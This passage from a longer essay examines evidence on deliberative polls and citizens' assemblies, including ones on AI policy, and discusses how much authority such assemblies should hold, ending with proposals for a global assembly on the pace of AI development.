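| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Fund a savings bond for every child born | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Members of each party also came to feel much warmer towards the other over one weekend. On a scale of 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed.

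These findings may not apply to most AI policy. The researchers chose the 26 proposals because the parties disagreed strongly about them, and the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21. Democrats and Republicans already mostly agree on testing and regulating AI, so deliberation has little partisan gap to close.

### Deliberative polls about AI

The largest published test on AI is a forum that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 expressed interest. The organisers invited 3,974 of those to an online weekend, which 1,545 completed. The other 1,502 interested people formed a control group, and 1,108 of them answered the second survey.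 Participants discussed what AI chatbots should and should not do, such as whether they should imitate humans or use people's past conversations.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 |
| Control group | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 |
| Significant opinion changes relative to the control group, out of 36 ratings | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is, before and after | 25% to 33% | 40% to 60% | 29% to 46% | 34% to 50% |
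| Thought AI has a positive impact, before and after | 78% to 82% | 56% to 61% | 66% to 75% | 50% to 54% |

The American result is close to null. Four of the 36 comparisons were significant at the usual threshold, and about two would be expected by chance if the event had no effect. The clearest American shift was in support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them, which fell by 0.6 points on the ten-point scale relative to the control group. In Brazil it fell by 1.1 points.

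One proposal was to let AI assistants say things that some people find offensive. American controls lowered their average rating of it from 5.3 to 4.8 without discussing anything. Participants also became less favourable, and researchers without a control group might have attributed that change to the event.

Participants learned something, but many still knew little. The share of Americans who could identify an accurate description of how chatbots work rose from 30% to 37%. In Brazil the share fell slightly, and it stayed below half in all four countries, although the answer was in the briefing materials. People can decide whether a chatbot should keep their conversations without understanding how it works, but they would need to understand much more to judge whether a particular safety test is adequate.

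Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, report on a Norwegian deliberative poll about using AI in placing refugees, moving people from welfare into work, and granting parole. After learning about these uses, participants were more supportive of them overall. The study had a control group, so the organisers can reasonably attribute the change to the event.

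In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for example in hiring or housing, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. Participants considered real legislative proposals, which makes the results more useful to lawmakers, but 52 people are too few for a precise estimate of what Coloradans would think. Even with a perfect random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way if half the sample supported a proposal.

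The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get a person's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences instead of inferring them from location or language. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the project. As in earlier company forums, the guiding questions were about how people should use the product, not whether companies should build it.

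### Who volunteers and who dominates

Volunteers differ from other people in ways that quotas and weighting cannot fully correct. In the Meta forum, 68% of American participants had at least some higher education, and the researchers weighted the answers to compensate. A control group can show whether the event changed the volunteers' minds, but not whether it would have changed anyone else's.

Even comparisons with a control group can be biased. In the Meta forum, 39% of the people invited to the weekend completed it, compared with 74% of the control group, who only had to fill in another survey. The people who attended may have been more curious about AI or more willing to reconsider their views. For America in One Room, the researchers checked whether participants had started out more open-minded than the control group, and found almost no difference in whether people thought their opponents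 had good reasons.

Once discussion starts, educated people may also argue more fluently without getting their way more often, at least when trained moderators run the groups. Marlène Gerber and colleagues used an updated Discourse Quality Index to score speeches from a 2009 deliberative poll of citizens from across the European Union. Some participants met every standard, but working-class members were less likely to contribute at a high level. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022), examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, from 21 deliberative polls, and found no regular or strong movement towards the views of socially advantaged members.

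### The influence of organisers and experts

The organisers' influence is harder to rule out, because each event usually has one set of briefing papers and one panel of experts. In America in One Room, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. That is good evidence about moderators, but participants cannot tell whether the briefing papers and experts left out an argument.

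Researchers disagree about how much the briefing matters. Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received information without discussion changed their opinions little or not at all. But in a 2003 study of an Australian citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that jurors changed their minds more while gathering information than in the formal discussion. This was a single small jury, so the finding may not be typical. If it is, whoever chooses the documents and speakers has a lot of power over the result.

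Support for AI rose in the Norwegian poll, and participants in Meta's forum became more positive about AI's effects. Learning may have caused these changes, since many fears come from unfamiliarity, but the balance of the materials could also have done so. Meta had an obvious interest in the outcome of its forum, although an advisory committee vetted the materials and supplied many of the experts. A stronger test would be to assign participants at random to one of two expert panels, chosen by organisations with opposing views, and compare the groups' recommendations. Few governments would pay to run an assembly twice, but a deliberative poll with hundreds of participants could be split this way at little extra cost.

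### Do groups push their members to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make like-minded people more extreme, a pattern he calls the law of group polarisation. One reason is that most of the arguments they hear support the side the group already favours. Another is that people adjust their views to stay in good standing with the others.

In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this with about 60 people in Colorado. Residents of liberal Boulder met in groups with one another, as did residents of conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder groups were generally more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and members of each group agreed with one another more.

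Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people with different views, giving them arguments on both sides and collecting opinions in confidential questionnaires. America in One Room shows that opponents can move closer together under such conditions. In the 21 polls that Luskin and colleagues analysed, groups became slightly more moderate on average. Even when Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues put like-minded Finns together to discuss immigration, under rules that encouraged them to listen and give reasons, they did not find the polarisation that Sunstein's theory predicts.

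About 80% of Americans favour a federal AI regulator, so even a perfectly representative group would start out lopsided. Members would mostly hear arguments for regulation, and the group could move further in that direction simply because few people were there to object. A citizens' assembly is more exposed to this shift than a deliberative poll because its members have to agree on a joint text, which adds pressure to go along with the majority. Organisers could ask a few members to prepare the best case against the popular option, and could hold a secret ballot before anyone drafts a recommendation.

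### Opinions that fade

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the America in One Room voters again in July 2020, ten months after the deliberation weekend. They combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into one score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 by July 2020. Across all the issues, the difference from the control group had disappeared. Feelings about the other party had largely reverted too.

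The researchers point out that a public consultation does not need the new opinions to last, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of an assembly whose recommendations go straight to a minister. The defence is weaker if the government expects the policy to keep public support for years, since even participants may forget why they favoured it.

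The study did find a lasting difference in voting. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, against 44.6% of the control group. The researchers argue that deliberating had made people more engaged with politics. But participants were slightly more liberal than the control group from the beginning, and the share with no more than a high school education was 11 points lower. The researchers tried to account for these differences with a statistical model, and still found an unexpected shift towards Biden among people with moderate views. The voting result is weaker evidence than the fading because it depends on that model, whereas the researchers measured the fading by asking the same people the same questions.

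### What is different about AI

A climate assembly can start from the scientific consensus that human emissions are warming the planet and spend its time on what to do. An assembly on frontier AI could not start that way, because experts still disagree about the basic facts. Hearing two speakers from each side would seem balanced but wouldn't show members how many experts hold each view.

Members could still make useful conditional recommendations. For example, an organiser might ask what the government should do if a model could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, rather than whether a model will be able to. The first question depends mainly on how much risk people will accept and whom they trust to decide, which ordinary citizens can judge as well as anyone. Officials could then apply the recommendation if a model gained that ability.

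Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. Meta's 2023 forum was about chatbots, but two years later the companies were asking about agents that can take actions. If an organiser takes six months to agree a briefing with experts, the models may have changed before the first session. General principles, such as wanting a person to approve important actions, last longer. An assembly could also meet again a year later to check whether its advice still made sense, which would cost less than starting over with new members.

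The third difference is that choices about frontier AI depend more on forecasts than on experience. On health questions, members can draw on their own lives as patients, and the Norwegian participants could compare an AI system with how officials now decide on parole. Nobody has encountered a superintelligence, so members cannot test an expert's claims against their own experience. They may rely instead on films or on whichever speaker sounds most confident.

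Some findings from deliberations on climate and health probably carry over to AI. In a well-run event, people can learn about an unfamiliar subject, treat opponents civilly and resist domination by the educated, and none of that seems to depend on the topic. The size and direction of opinion change are less likely to carry over. Findings about AI in hospitals or public services are a reasonable guide for a law on hiring algorithms but a poor one for a ban on superintelligence.

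### AI as a summariser and mediator

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, sorted the ways in which researchers had used large language models in democratic discussion into four roles:

- Summarising, for example condensing thousands of replies to a consultation.
- Aggregating, by writing statements that as many people as possible would support.
- Representing, by predicting how a person would vote on a proposal that the person has not seen.
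- Facilitating, by asking questions and keeping a discussion on its subject.

The best-known example of aggregation is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group in Britain wrote an opinion on a political question. One AI model wrote several possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statement. Members then wrote criticisms of it, and the system produced a revised version.

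More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to resemble the British population. However, the mediators were not professional facilitators, and 56% is a modest advantage over amateurs. Members also wrote to the machine instead of talking to one another. The experiments therefore show that AI can draft a text people will accept, which is one task in an assembly, but provide little evidence about whether people reason better with its help.

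In a later project that Lazar and Manuali discuss, Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a short list of statements meant to represent a whole group fairly. Of the people shown their assigned statement on abortion policy, 84% said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is impressive, but people may accept a statement that leaves out something they would have raised themselves.

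In other studies, people discuss policy with a chatbot instead of other citizens. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed a policy topic from one of four earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room and Meta's forum, for about ten minutes on average. The others chatted about travel.

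About 44% of those who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views. The average shifts in the policy group tended to go in the same direction as those in the original deliberative polls, a pattern absent among those who discussed travel. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence is broadly beneficial. But the shifts may also match because a chatbot and a briefing paper present the same standard arguments, or because the models learned in training from the results of some of the polls, which were already public.

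The chatbots also failed to reproduce the most attractive effect of deliberation, a narrower average gap between Democrats and Republicans. The original polls narrowed it by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Perhaps meeting political opponents softens people towards them.

In the study, individual ratings of proposals about chatbots moved by an average of 1.30 points after the conversations, compared with 0.94 for other political issues. Yet in Meta's forum, the American average had hardly moved relative to the control group. Both results would make sense if many people changed their minds about AI but in different directions, as Converse would have expected of weakly held opinions.

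Researchers disagree about how far to let AI into formal assemblies. McKinney, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens’ Assemblies*, describes eleven possible uses and thinks they could improve an assembly's quality if organisers are cautious. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such tools. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions because they think a fair procedure has value that predicting its outcome cannot replace. However, they think the models could help people find information and hold leaders to account.

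That caution matters even more when the subject is AI. It would be awkward for a Google DeepMind model to summarize an assembly's debate about restricting Google DeepMind, even if the summary were fair. People who distrust AI might also refuse to join a discussion that an AI runs, and an assembly on AI needs them. The Swiss members deliberated without AI. A reasonable compromise would be to let AI transcribe and translate, while members check any summary against the transcript and do the drafting and voting themselves.

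## What authority an assembly's recommendations carry

Nobody elects the members of a citizens' assembly, and nobody can vote them out. An MP who backs a bad AI law may lose their seat, but assembly members never have to answer for what they proposed. Everyone else therefore needs another reason to accept their recommendations.

### Landemore and Lafont

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore questions whether elections treat people as equally as they seem to. Everyone may vote, but winners tend to be richer, better educated and more confident than average, whereas a fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power. A lottery also produces a more varied group, and Landemore argues that people who think differently solve problems better together than a group of similar people, however able. She wants assemblies to publish their evidence and take ideas from outside.

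In Landemore's view, the equal access a lottery provides makes an assembly democratic, but a majority must also authorise the arrangement, for instance in a referendum, before the assembly may decide for others.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that assemblies with the power to decide would require everyone else to defer blindly. On its first day, a well-chosen assembly roughly matches the public. By the last day, its members have heard the evidence and some have changed their minds, as intended, so the assembly's views no longer match the public's. People outside have not heard the evidence and cannot change the result.

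Members of an assembly usually disagree, which weakens supporters' argument that outsiders can trust the members because they are ordinary people too. If 64 out of 100 back a proposal, an outsider cannot tell whether they would have joined the 64 or the 36 after a few weekends of study, and someone with firm religious views may have good reason to expect the 36.

One answer to Lafont is that citizens regularly defer to other people, including MPs and judges. She replies that this deference is not blind, because voters can remove an MP and a litigant can appeal. Defenders of assemblies can also point out that anyone may read the published evidence. Few people will, though, and reading it gives them no power to reject the conclusion.

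The objection mostly disappears if the assembly proposes and Parliament or the voters decide. Lafont supports assemblies in that role. She thinks they can help citizens challenge laws that informed people would reject, and can start a debate on subjects the public has not yet considered, including much of AI policy. She and Landemore still disagree about whether an assembly should ever have the last word. Lafont has the better case on irreversible decisions about AI, since people who deferred to an assembly and came to regret it would have no remedy.

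### Four links to public power

Governments have connected assemblies to actual decisions in several ways.

| Link | What officials must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing, though they may reply | Belgium's 2024 panel on AI |
| Duty to respond | Debate the recommendations and explain any rejection | The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community, since 2019 |
| Vote by elected members | Put the proposal to a vote | Paris, where the council passed a homelessness bill in 2024 that the city's assembly had drafted |
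| Referendum | Put the proposal to the voters | British Columbia, 2005 |

A duty to respond places little burden on a government, and it puts the government's reasons on the public record, which advice alone often fails to do. A compulsory vote goes further because voters can see how each member voted. Elected officials still make the decision in both cases.

A referendum takes the final decision on an assembly's recommendations away from elected politicians, and the recommendations may fail. In 2004, British Columbia's government asked 160 people chosen by lot to recommend a voting system, having promised in advance to put any change they proposed to a referendum. In May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the assembly's proposal, but the government had required 60%. In a second vote four years later, about 61% opposed it.

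Ireland has no fixed rule on the authority of an assembly's recommendations. In the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025), the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, explained that both houses of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, establish assemblies by resolution and that assemblies operate independently of the government. The finished report goes back to parliament. For the assembly on drugs, the two houses were then to refer the report to a committee, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Questions 8–15* (2024). *Citizens’ Assembly on Education* reproduces an exchange in which a Taoiseach told the Dáil, the lower house, that neither the government nor the Oireachtas had to accept every recommendation.

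### Ireland's abortion referendum

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution, giving a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman. The amendment banned abortion in almost all cases, and only another referendum could remove it. Few party leaders wanted to take responsibility for the subject. In 2016 the Oireachtas set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, and asked it to consider the amendment first.

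Members spent five weekends on the subject. In April 2017, 87% voted against keeping the amendment unchanged, and 64% thought abortion should be lawful without a woman having to give a reason, at least early in pregnancy. Most commentators had expected more cautious recommendations.

A parliamentary committee then spent the autumn reviewing the same evidence and some of its own. It recommended removing the amendment and allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The government published an outline of the law it would pass if the referendum succeeded, so voters knew roughly what would follow. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted for the change, on a turnout of 64%.

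Support for changing the constitution on abortion was about 20 points higher in Ireland's Citizens' Assembly than among voters in the 2018 referendum. People sometimes cite two similar figures, 64% in the assembly and 66.4% in the referendum, as proof that the assembly mirrored the country, but the 64% comes from a vote on what the law should allow, while the referendum was about the constitution. The assembly's members may have changed their views because they studied the issue, or the volunteers may have been more liberal from the start.

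The Irish assembly probably mattered most to politicians. Polls already showed that most people wanted abortion to be legal in more circumstances, and the assembly gave cautious members of the Dáil a reason to act on this. The authority to change the constitution came from voters, not the assembly, and any voter who distrusted its 99 citizens could vote no.

In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments, on the family and on care, by 68% and 74%. Both grew out of recommendations by a citizens' assembly on gender equality, but the government had changed the wording, and some people who supported the aims disliked the new text. An assembly's recommendation therefore doesn't guarantee public consent, and a government that rewrites it may also lose people who support its aims.

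### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention on Climate after the yellow vest protests, which began in 2018 over a fuel tax. From October 2019, 150 people chosen by lot considered how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

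The convention produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three: a 4% tax on large dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He accepted the other 146, but ministers and then parliament altered many of them. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train made the journey in under four hours. The climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. A promised referendum on adding the environment to the constitution never happened because the two houses of parliament could not agree on a text.

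In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre reported that the government had adopted about 10% of the proposals unaltered. The share would be higher if it included weakened versions, such as the flight ban. When the members met in February 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

Much of this bitterness came from the promise. Macron could not bind Parliament, which was entitled to amend the proposals and had good reason to examine 149 measures that would cost people money. If he had promised a reasoned reply to each proposal, the same law would have looked much more respectable. He also gave nobody outside the government the job of judging whether it had kept its word.

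### What the wider public thinks

Survey experiments can test whether people who took no part in an assembly give its conclusions any weight. Researchers give respondents short accounts of how a decision was made, varying the details at random. In *Scaling Up?*, Micha Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova found that people tended to see decision-making as more legitimate when a group of citizens chosen by lot had deliberated than when politicians had acted alone.

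For *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere surveyed 3,102 people in Belgium. Participants who read that a government had fully adopted an assembly's recommendations tended to express more political support than those who read about an ordinary decision by elected representatives. Those who read that the government had not adopted the recommendations tended to express less.

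If adopting an assembly's recommendations would raise a minister's support by as much as rejecting them would lower it, the minister can expect to gain support from convening the assembly only if the chance of accepting its advice is more than 50%. If rejection would lose twice as much support as adoption would gain, that chance must be more than two-thirds. A government that reasons this way will convene assemblies mainly where it needs them least, on questions where it already expects to like the answer.

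Every respondent in these experiments reads about the assembly, but many people would never hear of a real one, and an assembly on AI model testing would probably get less attention than one on abortion. The effects might then be smaller in both directions. People may also care who the members are. In a survey in Northern Ireland, Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020) found that people thought better of such a group if they saw its members as like themselves. Many people might not see the members of an AI assembly that way, since those unfamiliar with the subject seem less willing to volunteer.

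### Ireland's proposed assembly on AI

In December 2025 the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence called for a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, as RTÉ reported. The proposal was one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report.

The Dáil debated that report on 26 February 2026 (Oireachtas, 2026). The committee's chair, Malcolm Byrne, argued that every sector of society should discuss the benefits and pitfalls of AI. Darren O'Rourke, an opposition member, wanted to take the discussion beyond "the echo chambers of experts". Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, responded to the recommendations within her remit, such as a national AI office and better information on skills, but did not mention an assembly in her speech.

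The committee repeated the call in its second report, on 9 June. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives his reasons: earlier assemblies had created momentum on difficult issues, teenagers as young as 13 were worried about AI, and, according to an International Monetary Fund report, AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs.

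A week later, answering questions in the Dáil about the government's AI strategy, Martin offered a forum of government, unions and employers on AI in the workplace and agreed that ministers should consult young people, but did not propose an assembly (Oireachtas, 2026). In October he set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026), and the next day he announced the workplace forum (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). On 3 November Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly, this time on the technology's trade-offs (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026).

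The government's bodies may be useful, but they do a different job from an assembly. Unions and employers can negotiate a deal on retraining, which an assembly cannot do. But they are less able to speak for people who are too young to work, or who worry more about AI in schools or in their relationships than about jobs.

This episode also shows that a government with a majority controls the agenda. Either house can debate a resolution to set up an assembly, but the government decides whether it passes. In February 2025 a TD asked for an assembly on Irish unity. The reply, in the Oireachtas' *Citizens' Assembly* (2025), was that none was planned and that the Programme for Government, the agreement coalition parties write after an election, did not include one. The previous coalition's programme had promised assemblies on four subjects, including drugs. So although Irish assemblies are supposed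 to bring in people whom party politics leaves out, they usually depend on an agreement that only the parties negotiated.

If the assembly goes ahead, it needs a narrower question than "AI, digitalisation and technology", which would probably produce a list of general wishes. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests two suitable tasks. Members could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is little time to deliberate. They could also judge whether an institution's past actions were legitimate. Both tasks depend more on public values than on technical forecasts, and an Irish government could act on the answers itself, whereas most rules for AI models come from the European Union.

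### How much power to hand over

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such arrangements, called the Democracy Levels and modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Each level describes how far an organisation that could decide alone, such as an AI company, has handed a decision over to a democratic process. The paper's running example is a set of rules about how AI systems may try to persuade people.

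| Level | Who does what | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The organisation decides alone | It writes the rules |
| L1 | The process informs the organisation, which chooses when to ask and what | Citizens make recommendations, and the organisation interprets them |
| L2 | The process produces a finished decision, which stands unless the organisation vetoes or amends it by a method fixed in advance | Citizens write usable rules |
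| L3 | The decision is binding if it is feasible | The organisation has no veto |
| L4 | A condition agreed in advance starts a binding process automatically | For example, plans to deploy a new model could start one |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes | Citizens control the procedure as well as the rules |

An organisation can be at different levels for different subjects. A company might use L2 for releasing models and L4 for the rules its models follow. It might also accept L3 for only two years. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up too fast. The process must be representative and well informed, the organisation must be able to bind itself, and the public must know about the process and trust it. Otherwise the organisation may be stuck with a bad decision.

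Things went wrong in France because Macron's promise sounded like L2 on this scale, with proposals taking effect unless he vetoed them, but the members got something closer to L1. The AI companies' public forums have also been at L1, since the companies chose the questions and could use the answers as they liked.

A higher level is not always more democratic. If a company moves from L0 to L3, people who had no say gain some. If an elected parliament makes the same move, it transfers power from elected representatives to a few hundred people whom voters can't remove. Lafont's objection applies in full to the parliament but has much less force against the company. The scale is therefore a better guide for AI developers than for legislatures, which may do better to stop at L1 with a strict duty to respond, or at L2 with the vote left to MPs.

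Governments could use their spending to give an assembly some influence over companies. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a randomly selected council that would choose a few model constitutions, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Only developers that adopted one of them could win US federal contracts. Companies could refuse and lose the contracts, so the council's choices would not be binding. A president who disliked those choices could buy from other developers, unless Congress had written the condition into law.

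### A global assembly on the pace of AI

National assemblies cannot settle how fast the world's most capable models should develop. In a September 2026 essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a global assembly to do so. That month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had each called for the industry to pace its progress. Landemore and Tang explain that the labs would struggle to do this alone because each fears that its rivals will race ahead, and the governments in Washington and Beijing fear the same about each other.

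Landemore and Tang compare both contests to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario taken from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone holds their position, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Suppose a lab scores 2 if it races, whatever its rival does. If it slows down, it scores 4 when the rival also slows down and 0 when the rival does not. Slowing down is the better choice if the lab thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, since at 50% its expected score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as for racing. The labs can therefore slow down without a world government forcing them, if each is confident enough that the other will too.

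Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Independent evaluators inside the labs can do some of the verifying, but the labs bring them in and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to be reassured. An assembly that reflected the world's population and was independent of labs and governments would be harder to dismiss. It could not inspect a model itself, but it could presumably decide what the evaluators should look for and when development should pause.

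The argument depends on the scores. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 instead of 2, a lab does better by racing whatever the rival does, and trust will not help. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and Landemore and Tang say the labs are not in one. They may be right about some company heads. But President Donald Trump, rejecting calls for a slowdown that September, told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Reassurance about rivals would not sway someone who believes that. An assembly might still help if its evidence persuaded such a leader that a lone lead was worth less than it seemed, but that is harder than acting as a witness.

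A month before, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a faster and broader plan with three stages:

- A consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. It could produce a draft within months.
- Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
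- National and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

Landemore admits that the chatbot stage would have limited legitimacy. Users are not a fair sample of humanity, and her essay cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found the values of AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. She argues in defence that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the documents away. Those corrections took more than a century in some countries, but the plan is meant to influence decisions within a few years. The companies whose conduct is in question would also run the first consultation and summarise the results.

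Other campaigners want a place in existing negotiations. The Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. It launched a white paper in July 2026, around events in Geneva, and later that month published recommendations for the next session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One of its backers, the non-profit Connected by Data, had already considered several designs, including regional panels that would feed into scientific reports or summits, according to its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024). Such panels would be L1 on the Democracy Levels, so diplomats could agree to them without giving anything up, but could also ignore the results.

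### Who would convene it, and who would obey?

Landemore wants the United Nations to be the convener, the obvious choice since no other body includes nearly every country. In Fortune (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota proposed that the UN commission global deliberation on AI and leave the design to others. In an article on the Democracy Without Borders website, Landemore then described plans to launch a permanent global assembly at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, but the agreements reached there did not create one. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that by March 2025 campaigners were setting up an assembly themselves, with climate as its first subject.

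Campaigners can organise an assembly without permission in most places. A Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery met online in 2021 and presented its conclusions at the Glasgow climate conference, where they had little visible effect. A global assembly on AI would need members from China, and it is hard to see how organisers could recruit those members at random, or protect any who criticised government policy, without the Chinese government's agreement.

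The composition of a global assembly would also cause trouble. If its 1,000 members matched the world's population, about 170 would be Chinese and about 40 American. That is fair by the principle of equal chances, but an American senator would object to it first. American voters could not remove any of the members or reject the result. Lafont's objection would therefore apply on a global scale, with no referendum to answer it as there was in Ireland.

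Nobody would have to follow the assembly's recommendations. Landemore compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She acknowledges that many signatories violate the declaration daily, but expects countries that defect from the assembly's recommendations to face penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research or chip-sharing arrangements. Those penalties might persuade a middle-sized country to comply, but they are much less likely to persuade the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips that would be shared.

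American politics also suggests that governments may not act even when they know what people want. Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The administration still rejected a slowdown. Unlike polls, an assembly could show that people hold these opinions even after studying and debating the issue. Ministers could then no longer use the public's lack of understanding as an excuse, but they would have the same reasons for racing to develop AI.

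Companies may be easier to bind than governments, because they can commit themselves by contract. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. They could also agree to let an assembly set the thresholds those evaluators apply, with any veto limited to grounds published in advance. That arrangement would be L2. A company acting alone would worry about its competitors, so it could make its promise take effect only once the other leading developers had signed. Lawmakers would still have to deal with any developer that refused.

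Supporters should ask whether they would accept an answer they disliked. Many people who want a global assembly on AI expect it to recommend slowing down. But Landemore notes that people in Africa and India tend to put development first in their views on AI, and members from poorer countries might decide that faster progress in medicine or farming was worth more risk. Before the assembly met, each government, company and campaign group that wanted to cite the verdict could publish what it would do after a vote to slow down and after a vote to speed up.
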